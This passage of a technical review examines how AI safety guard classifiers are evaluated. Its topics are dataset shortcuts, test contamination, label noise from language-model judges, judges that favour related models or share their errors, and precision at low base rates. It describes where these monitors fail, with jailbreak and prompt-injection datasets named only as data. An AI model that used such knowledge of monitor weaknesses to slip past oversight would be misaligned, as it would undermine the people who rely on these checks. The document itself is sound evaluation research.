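None of the methods came close to closing the gap. The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions, which improved accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21 points but reduced it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The activations that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so erasing one also damages the other.

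The shortcut features themselves explain little of the gap. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcut features cause the gap. Feng and colleagues' experiment with added refusals is stronger evidence that a specific shortcut causes errors.

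### What the gap includes

Scores can fall in a leave-one-dataset-out test for several reasons besides artifacts. Leaving out Mosscap removes nearly every example of password extraction, so some of the 20-point fall may occur because the classifier was trained on very few attacks of that kind. Scores may also fall because the datasets follow different label policies.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the choice of cutoff. Fomin's accuracy figures are based on flagging every prompt that scores above 0.5, but the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. The overall AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but it is calculated by ranking scores from 17 separately trained classifiers together, so differences in their scales could lower it.

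Other features of the study make the gap look smaller. About 10 percent of the prompts, all harmless, have exact copies in another dataset, so leaving out one dataset doesn't remove every copy from training. Some of the ordinary harmless datasets were also so easy that the classifier scored almost perfectly on them whether or not it had trained on them, which pulls the average gap towards zero.

The gap in Fomin's results shows how classifiers cope with any unfamiliar source. It doesn't isolate the difference between synthetic and real text, because the datasets include both. The Enron emails, for instance, are real. The loss in a real product could be larger if its traffic is unlike all the datasets, or smaller if the traffic resembles some of them. Guard models may also behave differently from linear classifiers. At the same 3 percent false-positive rate, Llama Guard caught 97 percent of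 the plain harmful requests and Fomin's classifier caught 64 percent, although Llama Guard may have been trained on similar requests.

### Test prompts in the training data

Leaving a dataset out of training is a fair test only if there is no contamination, meaning the classifier hasn't been exposed to the dataset's prompts some other way. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that modern language models were pretrained on the popular public prompt-injection datasets. If so, a detector built on one of these models has already been exposed to those prompts, even in a leave-one-dataset-out test.

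Contamination can also happen while a team assembles its training data. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers planned to test it on PL-Guard, a public benchmark. They had also collected PL-Guard as a training source because it was so well annotated, and they didn't notice the overlap until they audited each source. By comparing the texts, they found that their training data contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard's test set and 765 of its 900 adversarial items. They dropped PL-Guard from their results.

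The effect on scores is hard to predict. *Hubble* (2025) tested it by training language models with and without test questions mixed into their pretraining data. A single copy of a question raised accuracy on some benchmarks, but the models mostly did no better on unseen questions from the same benchmark. These benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, so the effect on a safety classifier could differ.

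*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its developers found at least 21 percent of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts in their guard's training data. Even so, ten of the 14 other guards in their main comparison scored higher on that test. On a Russian prompt-injection set that the team had assembled itself, the overlap was at least 27 percent, and the guard caught 99.9 percent of the attacks, more than any other guard. The overlap may have raised the second score, but some of the other guards may also have had test prompts in their training data.

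A classifier's score can also collapse on a new test because the test uses a different definition of what to flag, so a collapse doesn't prove memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and attributes the drop to contamination. But the detector is meant to find prompt injection, which plain harmful requests don't contain. When Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector, it flagged none of the plain harmful requests, 74 percent of the jailbreaks and all of the password-extraction attempts. The difference in definitions therefore seems to explain the zero on JailbreakBench.

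### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as a security team asking how to get around multi-factor authentication. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but scored only 33.8 percent on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by just 6.5 points. Young suggests that the large falls may reflect contamination, where public test prompts end up in training data, and that Granite generalises better.

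The two sets have different mixes of prompts. About 38 percent of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7 percent of the new ones (the first figure is approximate because the counts by source don't quite add up). Passing nearly everything therefore raises a guard's accuracy much more on the public set than on the new one. Recall avoids this problem because it counts only harmful prompts. The last two columns are calculated from Young's totals, and are ranges because the totals don't show how each guard did on the ten harmless new prompts.

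| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall was about the same on both sets, so nearly all of that loss comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts. The falls for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the newer Granite guard reflect worse performance, not just the different mix of prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 held steady because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. It also misjudged 34 percent of the harmless ones, so its steady score is a poor reason to prefer it.

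Much of the real falls could be due to the new prompts being harder. The public requests are mostly blunt, while Young wrote the new ones to look legitimate. Some of the new prompts' labels are also debatable. One of the "boundary cases" asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and the error figures for that category count a miss whenever a guard allows a prompt. Another new prompt asks a chatbot to ignore a shop's return policy, which few guards have any rule against. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another, but labels based on the guards' own policies might differ from theirs. Young concedes that the results can't prove contamination.

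The public set includes several hundred jailbreaks that people collected from real users in 2022 and 2023, and harmless messages that people wrote to the OpenAssistant project, so this is not a comparison of synthetic prompts with real ones. Qwen3Guard did well on that set and badly on prompts composed for a study. Real prompts can therefore also inflate a score once they have been public long enough for developers to train on them.

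A lower score on new prompts is evidence of contamination only if the new prompts are no harder than the old ones. Scale AI created GSM1K, a school mathematics test that imitates the style and difficulty of the public test GSM8K. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), some leading models scored about the same on both, while some Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new questions. The drop was also related to the probability a model assigned to the text of the old questions. A high probability is a sign that the model was trained on them.

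A safety version would need new requests that match the public ones in topic, bluntness and label policy. WildGuard's training data is public, so researchers can also run a more direct check. They can search that data for Young's 1,300 public prompts, remove any matches and near-copies from the test, and see how much of the fall remains.

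## Can the labels be trusted when a model writes them too?

A test score depends on the labels as much as on the texts. In a synthetic dataset, a label can come from the instruction that produced the text, from a model that judged the text afterwards, or from people.

The intended label takes the least work. A developer asks a generator for a harmful prompt and labels whatever comes back as harmful. But the generator may refuse or write something milder than the developer wanted, and a prompt meant as a harmless look-alike can end up containing real instructions for doing harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a translation model that refused in Swahili. An English keyword check missed the refusal, which entered the data as a harmless prompt.

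A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to grade or label text. It reads what the generator wrote, so it can catch these failures, but it can also misapply the policy. *FlexGuard* (2026) used a judge to score the risk of existing examples and found that the scores sometimes contradicted the datasets' labels, usually because the judge had misread the rubric or analysed the text incompletely. Judges can also fail on whole groups of texts. When HaloGuard's developers had a model check whether 30 Amharic translations kept the harmful intent of the originals, it rejected 29 that a manual review found accurate.

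Human annotators get tired, misread things and interpret the policy differently. The usual measure of how well several annotators agree is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would agree if annotators assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

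### The labels in WildGuard's data

For the training set, Han and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human annotators on 500 items. For the test set, they measured how well the annotators agreed with one another.

| Question | GPT-4 agreed with the human vote (training data) | Fleiss' kappa among annotators (test data) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 92% | 0.55 |
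| Is the reply harmful? | 82% | 0.50 |
| Does the reply refuse? | 95% | 0.72 |

About 46 percent of the test prompts are harmful, so Pₑ for prompts is about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 means two annotators agreed on roughly 78 percent of prompts. If the annotators made mistakes independently, each would be right about 87 percent of the time and the majority of three about 95 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same confusing prompts.

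The 82 percent agreement on whether replies were harmful is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 83 percent of the replies in WildGuardTest are harmless. A labeller that called every reply harmless would agree with the human labels about as often as GPT-4 did in the audit. The 500 audited items may have had a different mix of harmful and harmless replies, but without a kappa for the audit, it is hard to tell how far the agreement exceeds chance.

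OpenAI's Moderation API labelled the 1,888 prompts from real users, and it had an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat in the same paper. Most of these labels could still be right. If, for example, 7 percent of real messages are harmful and the API catches 15 percent of those, it misses about 60 harmful messages in every 1,000, so about 6 percent of the messages it passes are harmful. The harmful half of the sample is limited to the kinds of harm that the API detects.

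The origins of these labels are easy to lose track of. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard trained on the same data. It uses the labels unchanged and describes them as human-annotated.

### How developers check a judge against people

Checks on other datasets vary a lot in rigour. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, two students reviewed 128 items; one agreed with every label and the other with 99.2 percent. Because they also checked whether each explanation fitted its label, they saw the model's answer before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. Even finding no errors in 128 items doesn't rule out an error rate of nearly 3 percent.

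*CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a Chinese guard, had three professional content reviewers label 1,000 prompts. A jury of models matched their consensus on 86.4 percent of them. The paper concludes that the jury approaches expert reliability, but the experts agreed with one another more often than the jury agreed with them. Their average kappa was 0.888, and raw agreement is never lower than kappa, so they agreed on at least 88.8 percent of the prompts on average.

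*Chain of Risk* (2026) makes a stronger case for model judges. On 80 samples of model output, the correlation between the judges' risk scores and people's was about 0.8, slightly higher than the correlation among people's own scores. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators on 3,000 replies, most of them in South Asian languages. It attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67.

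High average agreement with people can also hide a systematic error. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the least affected by irrelevant phrases. Combining judges into a panel reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a classifier is right about 90 percent of items and the test labels are wrong for 8 percent. The measured accuracy depends on how often the two are wrong about the same item. Let c be the share of items that the classifier gets wrong, l the share with a wrong label, and b the share where both are wrong. With only two possible labels, a wrong classifier and a wrong label always match, so the test counts the item as correct:

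measured accuracy = 1 − c − l + 2b

| Overlap between the errors | b | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82% |
| Independent errors | 0.8% | 83.6% |
| Half the label errors coincide with the classifier's | 4% | 90% |
| All the label errors coincide with the classifier's | 8% | 98% |

The classifier's true accuracy is 90 percent in every row. If its errors are independent of the errors in the labels, the classifier and the label are both right on 0.90 × 0.92 of items and both wrong on 0.10 × 0.08, so they agree on 83.6 percent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation as its baseline for how often two unrelated models should agree.

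A perfect classifier would score 92 percent on this test, 6 points below the flawed classifier in the last row. Noisy labels can therefore reverse a ranking as well as raise or lower scores.

A classifier tends to learn the mistakes of the model that labelled its training data. If the same model also labels the test set, those mistakes don't lower the classifier's measured accuracy. For example, if the model wrongly marks questions about picking locks as harmful, the classifier's false positives on such questions count as correct answers, whereas they would count as errors with independent human labels.

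WildGuardTest's labels come from people, which avoids most of this problem. But Han and colleagues rechecked only the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, so the recheck could not catch mistakes that GPT-4 shared with them. GPT-4 also labelled much of WildGuard's training data, so WildGuard is more likely to make the same mistakes that remain in the test labels.

### Evidence from synthetic test collections

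The closest experiment on synthetic texts with synthetic labels comes from web search. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used a test collection with 51 queries written by people and 31 written by models. Both human experts and GPT-4 had judged which passages were relevant to each query.

Search systems scored higher when GPT-4 labelled the passages than when humans did, by an estimated 0.207 on NDCG, a 0-to-1 measure of how well a system puts relevant passages first. This was partly because GPT-4 more readily called borderline passages relevant. Systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.032 on a second measure, but their extra gain on NDCG was too small to distinguish from zero.

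The systems' ranking changed less than their scores, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic collections are safer for comparing systems than for measuring absolute performance. That holds as long as the labels favour all the systems about equally. It could fail for safety classifiers if only some of them learned from the model that labelled the test.

### Judges that favour related models

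Li, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of using the same model as teacher and judge in *Preference Leakage* (2025). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged which copy gave better answers to new questions.

When GPT-4o and Gemini judged each other's students, each gave its own student a win rate 24 to 28 percent above the average of the two judges' figures. For example, a student's win rate would be 24 percent above the average if its teacher had it winning 62 percent of comparisons and the other judge had it winning 38 percent. The effect was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so it depends on the pair. The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in training and was largest for the smallest students.

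Such a preference could mean that a model's answers are better by its own reasonable standards. Two studies from 2026 address this by comparing how different judges rate the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that answers from four open model families received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Adjusting for human preferences did not shrink the effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight current models rank one another's answers to 620 doctors' questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight.

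Other work has found no clear sign that judges favor models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to pass replies from those models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores and found family effects of at most 0.035 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of these studies had the judge pick the better answer, not decide whether a text broke a rule. A safety classifier also outputs a verdict rather than prose with a recognisable style. The favouritism matters most for tests of reply classifiers, where the judge may be labelling replies from a chatbot related to it. If the judge is more lenient with those replies, it will label some harmful ones as harmless.

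### Unrelated models make the same mistakes

Using a judge from another company should reduce favouritism, but it may not make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even from different companies.

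Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This raised the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those related to it, and lowered that of stronger models. A small safety classifier tested against a large model's labels is like the weaker models in this study, so its measured accuracy may also be too high.

Goel and colleagues found that judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

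Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each. The ten judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate on a general test, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

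On pairs of replies from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the three frontier models averaged 71 percent accuracy, and their majority vote was less accurate, at 68 percent. Some of the errors they shared may come from wrong labels in the dataset, which would count against every model that judged the pair correctly.

A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialised decision models were correlated with those of language models. Mixing strong and weak judges helped more in Hossain and colleagues' study. On the safety data, a panel of six frontier models was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Adding five small open models raised that to 3.1, and raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 67 to 71 percent.

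Similarly, *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that for three of the four biases tested, a second judge corrected fewer of the first judge's biased verdicts when both came from the same model family.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how wording affects chatbot safety, combined several of these precautions. It used Claude as the judge and tested no Claude models. GPT-4o rescored 250 of the replies, and a person labelled 185 without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person and the judge agreed on unsafe replies with a kappa of 0.86. The human labels are the most valuable of these checks, because a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

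### Policy disagreements are not label errors

A label is an error if it is wrong under the policy the annotators were supposed to follow. A company with a different policy may need to relabel the item, but that does not make the original label a mistake. For example, one benchmark labels a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. That label is defensible under a policy against hostile language, but HaloGuard's policy treats the request as a harmless language exercise.

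Adding annotators can correct careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when the dataset's policy differs from the product's. A developer can separate the two problems by having the same people label a sample twice, once under each policy. Labels that change between rounds mostly reflect a difference in policy. Items on which people still disagree under a single policy are either ambiguous or hard to read, and the developer should report them separately instead of forcing a single label on them.

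### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with its English benchmarks. Using HaloGuard's written policy, they classified 648 as errors by the guard, 731 as benchmark mislabels and 41 as ambiguous.

Nearly all the mislabels were prompts wrongly labeled harmful in the benchmark. Of the prompts that the guard passed but were labeled harmful, 77 percent counted as mislabels, compared with only 3 percent of those that it flagged but were labeled harmless. Correcting the labels cut the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 percent and raised its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

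Some of the corrections are convincing, since "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" are odd things to call harmful. But the review used the policy that HaloGuard was trained to follow, so it also counted policy differences as benchmark mistakes. The developers say their policy doesn't treat a bare insult aimed at the chatbot as a harmful request, but ToxicChat, one of their seven benchmarks, was built to find such messages.

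The reviewers also knew what the guard had predicted, because they had to decide whether its prediction or the benchmark's label was right. A blind review would have shown them only the prompt and the policy.

The larger problem is that they reviewed only the prompts on which the guard and the labels disagreed. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The guard is wrong on 100 and the labels are wrong on 80, including 40 on which both are wrong. The guard then disagrees with the labels on 100 prompts, 60 because the guard is wrong and 40 because the label is. Its measured accuracy is 90 percent, which matches its true accuracy. After the developer reviews the disagreements and fixes the 40 bad labels, measured accuracy rises to 94 percent. True accuracy is still 90 percent, because the 40 prompts on which both are wrong still count as correct answers.

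Reviewing only failures cannot lower a developer's score, because each corrected label turns a failure into a success. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound because the review did not cover every failure. But the review covered none of the apparent successes, so the corrected figures could also be too high.

One of the corrected figures is also hard to explain. The false-positive rate fell from 4.3 to 3.2 percent, and the developers attribute almost all of the drop to missed prompts being relabelled as harmless, which enlarged the pool of harmless prompts. For this to explain the drop, the pool would have had to grow by about a third. Even if every missed prompt had been relabelled, that much growth would require more than three harmful prompts for every harmless one, but harmless prompts are the majority in WildGuardTest and ToxicChat.

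HaloGuard's main comparison with other guards is fair because it uses the original labels. Its corrected F1 of 95.3 can't be compared with the other guards' scores, because some of the same corrections would presumably have raised those scores too.

A fairer review would add a random sample of the prompts on which the guard and the benchmark agree, hide both verdicts from the reviewers, and rescore every guard on the corrected labels. In the example above, 40 of the 900 agreements are shared errors, so a random sample of 200 would contain about nine of them.

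## What does a benchmark score mean when harmful requests are rare?

Even a test with perfect labels can mislead if harmful items are much more common in it than in real traffic. About 46 percent of the prompts in WildGuardTest are harmful. Markov, Zhang and colleagues reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023) that in a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, taken in 2022 or earlier, only 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats.

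OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages, possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 percent, and signs of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot in 0.03 percent. These categories describe users in distress, who may not be asking for anything harmful. The rates also depend on whether messages or users are counted. About 0.15 percent of weekly users had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, three times the share of messages, even though the message figure also includes implicit signs.

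The base rate for all harmful requests is higher than for any one category, and it varies by product. In ToxicChat, whose users were trying out a research demo, about 7 percent of messages were toxic. Classifiers that check replies can also face low base rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and one kind of model misbehaviour it tracked occurred at a rate of 35 per 100,000.

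### From the base rate to precision

Let r be a classifier's recall, f its false-positive rate and π the base rate. Harmful items that the classifier flags make up rπ of all items, and harmless items that it flags make up f(1 − π). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average recall of 90.5 percent and an average false-positive rate of 4.3 percent for its smaller guard. The table shows what those rates would imply at different base rates.

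| Base rate | Precision | F1 | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93 | 0.05 |
| 7% | 61% | 73 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 18% | 29 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4 | 47 |
| 0.05% | 1% | 2 | 95 |

At a base rate of one in a thousand, a million messages would include 1,000 harmful ones. The guard would catch 905 of them, but it would also flag about 43,000 of the 999,000 harmless messages. HaloGuard's developers report an average precision of 91.8 percent. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a companion guard for replies, repeats that figure. It applies only to the mix of prompts in their benchmarks.

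The formula is easier to use when written as odds:

odds that a flagged item is harmful = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

This guard's recall is 21 times its false-positive rate (r / f = 21), so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 21 at any base rate. Even odds become 21 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 47. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, half of the flags would be correct if the false-positive rate were about 0.09 percent, roughly a forty-seventh of the reported rate. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

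False positives also distort estimates of the base rate. If 0.05 percent of messages are harmful and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags another 0.05 percent, the share of messages flagged will be twice the true rate. OpenAI warns that, for this reason, its estimates are sensitive to small differences in measurement.

The effect of low precision depends on what the software does with flagged messages. Blocking 47 harmless messages for every harmful one would make most products unusable, but the same ratio may be acceptable if flagged messages go to a slower, more accurate classifier instead.

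### F1 at different base rates

F1 can be written in the same terms:

F1 = 2rπ / (π + rπ + f(1 − π))

In the table above, F1 falls from 93 to 2 even though the guard's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. This means F1 scores from test sets with different base rates, such as WildGuardTest and ToxicChat, can't be compared directly.

The base rate can also change which of two classifiers has the higher F1. On ToxicChat, LR-GUARD had a recall of 91 percent and a false-positive rate of 5.3 percent when trained on WildGuardMix, and a recall of 85 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.4 percent when trained on ToxicChat. On a balanced set, those rates would give the WildGuardMix version a slightly higher F1, about 93 compared with 91. At a base rate of 1 percent, its F1 would be about 25, and the ToxicChat version's would be about 53.

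Accuracy is even less informative when harmful items are rare. When Markov and colleagues audited their annotators' labels, annotators and auditors agreed on nearly everything because nearly everything was harmless. For each category, the team therefore audited 10 texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the model had scored above 50 percent, and calculated F1 on those. This F1 helps find categories in which annotators make many mistakes, but it depends on the artificial mix of texts, so it can't be read as a rate for real traffic.

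A developer comparing guards should look at recall and the false-positive rate separately, then calculate precision using the product's base rate. The calculated precision will still be wrong if recall or the false-positive rate is different on real prompts. For most products, a change in the false-positive rate has the larger effect.

### Ordinary harmless messages

When 999 of every 1,000 messages are harmless, users' experience of a guard depends almost entirely on how it treats harmless messages. At a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 58 percent chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster, so a nurse or a crime novelist may have messages flagged repeatedly while most users never do.

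*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a harmless prompt, such as a question about how police detect fraud, that resembles a harmful one. A baseline false positive is an ordinary message that doesn't resemble a harmful one, but that the classifier flags because of something like unusual formatting.

An early version of HaloGuard flagged ordinary harmless text because of a gap in its training data. Its developers had translated the harmful training prompts into other languages but not the harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. A test made of harmless English prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about weapons, would not have exposed this error.

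Look-alikes are useful for testing whether a classifier has learned more than keywords, but they are a small part of most traffic. If they make up a share w of harmless messages, the overall false-positive rate is

f = w × (rate on look-alikes) + (1 − w) × (rate on ordinary messages)

Suppose 1 percent of a product's harmless messages are look-alikes, meaning that they resemble harmful ones. If the guard flags 20 percent of the look-alikes and 0.5 percent of the other harmless messages, it flags about 0.7 percent of harmless messages overall, and ordinary messages account for 71 percent of these false flags. Cutting the rate on look-alikes from 20 to 5 percent would be a large improvement on a benchmark, but would lower the overall rate only to about 0.55 percent.

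Synthetic datasets tend to have the opposite mix. HaloGuard's developers aimed for a corpus with 35 percent harmful prompts, 47 percent harmless look-alikes and 18 percent general harmless prompts, and they steered many of the general prompts towards phrases found in harmful ones. This is a sensible way to train a classifier on difficult cases. The developers warn that a guard trained on too little ordinary text looks fine on benchmarks but fails in deployment. Harmless prompts written by a model, whether meant to be confusing or ordinary, are still not a sample of what users send.

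### PGuard's test on real messages

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, directly compares how often guards flag prompts from over-refusal benchmarks, which contain harmless prompts that sound harmful, and prompts from collections treated as harmless traffic. It tests several guards, including its own, PGuard, which reads the internal activations of the chatbot it protects. The two benchmarks are XSTest, which is hand-written, and OR-Bench, whose prompts were written by a language model. The two collections are Alpaca, a set of instructions that a GPT-3 model wrote in 2023, and WildChat, which contains real conversations. The table shows the percentage of prompts each guard flagged.

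| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| PGuard (one of six versions) | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |
| WildGuard | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| GradSafe | 14.89 | 5.93 | 0.14 | 1.45 |

Every guard flagged a larger share of the real prompts than of the model-written instructions. The share was 9 times as large for WildGuard, 30 times for Qwen3Guard and 43 times for YuFeng-XGuard. The developers also report the average of the two rates, which for Qwen3Guard is 6.73 percent, far from its rate on either collection.

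Some of the flags on WildChat may be correct, because its users do send harmful requests. Han and colleagues took some of WildGuard's harmful training prompts from it. The WildChat column is therefore an upper estimate of the false-positive rate unless someone has removed every harmful message. Strict mode also raises Qwen3Guard's figure, and training on WildChat prompts gave WildGuard an advantage over guards that had never trained on them. Alpaca's instructions are mostly short, plain tasks, so comparing them with WildChat mixes the effects of who wrote the prompts and what they ask for.

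The over-refusal benchmarks were a poor guide to the WildChat results. YuFeng-XGuard did better than WildGuard on OR-Bench but flagged nearly twice as many WildChat prompts. WildGuard did better than YuFeng-XGuard on XSTest, but GradSafe had the worst XSTest result in the table and flagged the fewest WildChat prompts. GradSafe's low WildChat rate is not a reason to prefer it, because its F1 on one set of jailbreaks was 38, while the other guards in the table scored at least 78.

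The choice of harmless traffic also affects estimates of how much work a two-stage design saves. Alibaba's team proposes running PGuard on everything and sending only flagged replies to a second, slower guard. On Alpaca, PGuard flagged 0.215 percent of replies, about a quarter of which the second guard confirmed. From that flag rate, the team estimates that the design saves 99.8 percent of the second guard's work. On WildChat, the PGuard versions with reported results flagged 4.4 to 5.4 percent of replies. With similar traffic, the second guard would have to process 20 to 25 times as many replies as the estimate assumes.

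Testing a classifier on a product's own traffic removes the need to choose a stand-in for that traffic. Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers this way, as the next section describes.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

An operator usually decides first what share α of harmless requests the classifier may wrongly flag, then sets the threshold τ so that this share scores above it. The share of harmful requests that the classifier catches at τ is called recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

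Two guards with similar F1 scores can catch very different shares of harmful items at a low false-positive rate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a small classifier that outputs a score in a single step, and compared it with a guard trained on the same data that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. LeanGuard's average F1 score was about 83, and the reasoning guard's was about 82. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, however, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of the harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1 percent.

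Na attributes the difference to the reasoning guard's scores, which are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Suppose a guard gives practically the same top score to 80 percent of harmful items and 3 percent of harmless ones. If the operator accepts a 3 percent false positive rate, recall is 80 percent. To lower that rate to 1 percent, the operator has to drop two thirds of the flagged harmless items. Because their scores are barely different from those of the flagged harmful items, about two thirds of the correct flags are lost too, and recall falls to about 27 percent. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because only their order matters.

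Na took the reasoning guard's scores from the probability of the word "harmful" in its verdict, and the size of the gap may depend on that choice. Praharaj and Kasundra showed with Llama Guard 3 that reading a guard's probabilities another way can give a much better ranking. Na therefore claims only that LeanGuard retains substantially more recall. The comparison also involves just one guard of each kind.

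If 0.1 percent of messages were harmful, LeanGuard's own result of 44.8 percent recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate would mean a precision of about 4 percent, with more than half of the harmful messages missed. Its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic could well be lower at the same threshold, though, because safety benchmarks contain many harmless messages that resemble harmful ones.

### How many harmless examples are enough?

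Showing that a false-positive rate is very low takes a lot of harmless examples. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent items is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives approximately

f ≈ 3 / n

So if a classifier flags none of n harmless items, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its rate on similar items is below about 3 / n. With a few flags, the bound is higher:

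| Flags observed | Upper bound on the rate | Items needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,500 |

A guard that flags 0.05 percent of harmless items on average has only a 22 percent chance of flagging none among 3,000, so a developer should plan for some false flags.

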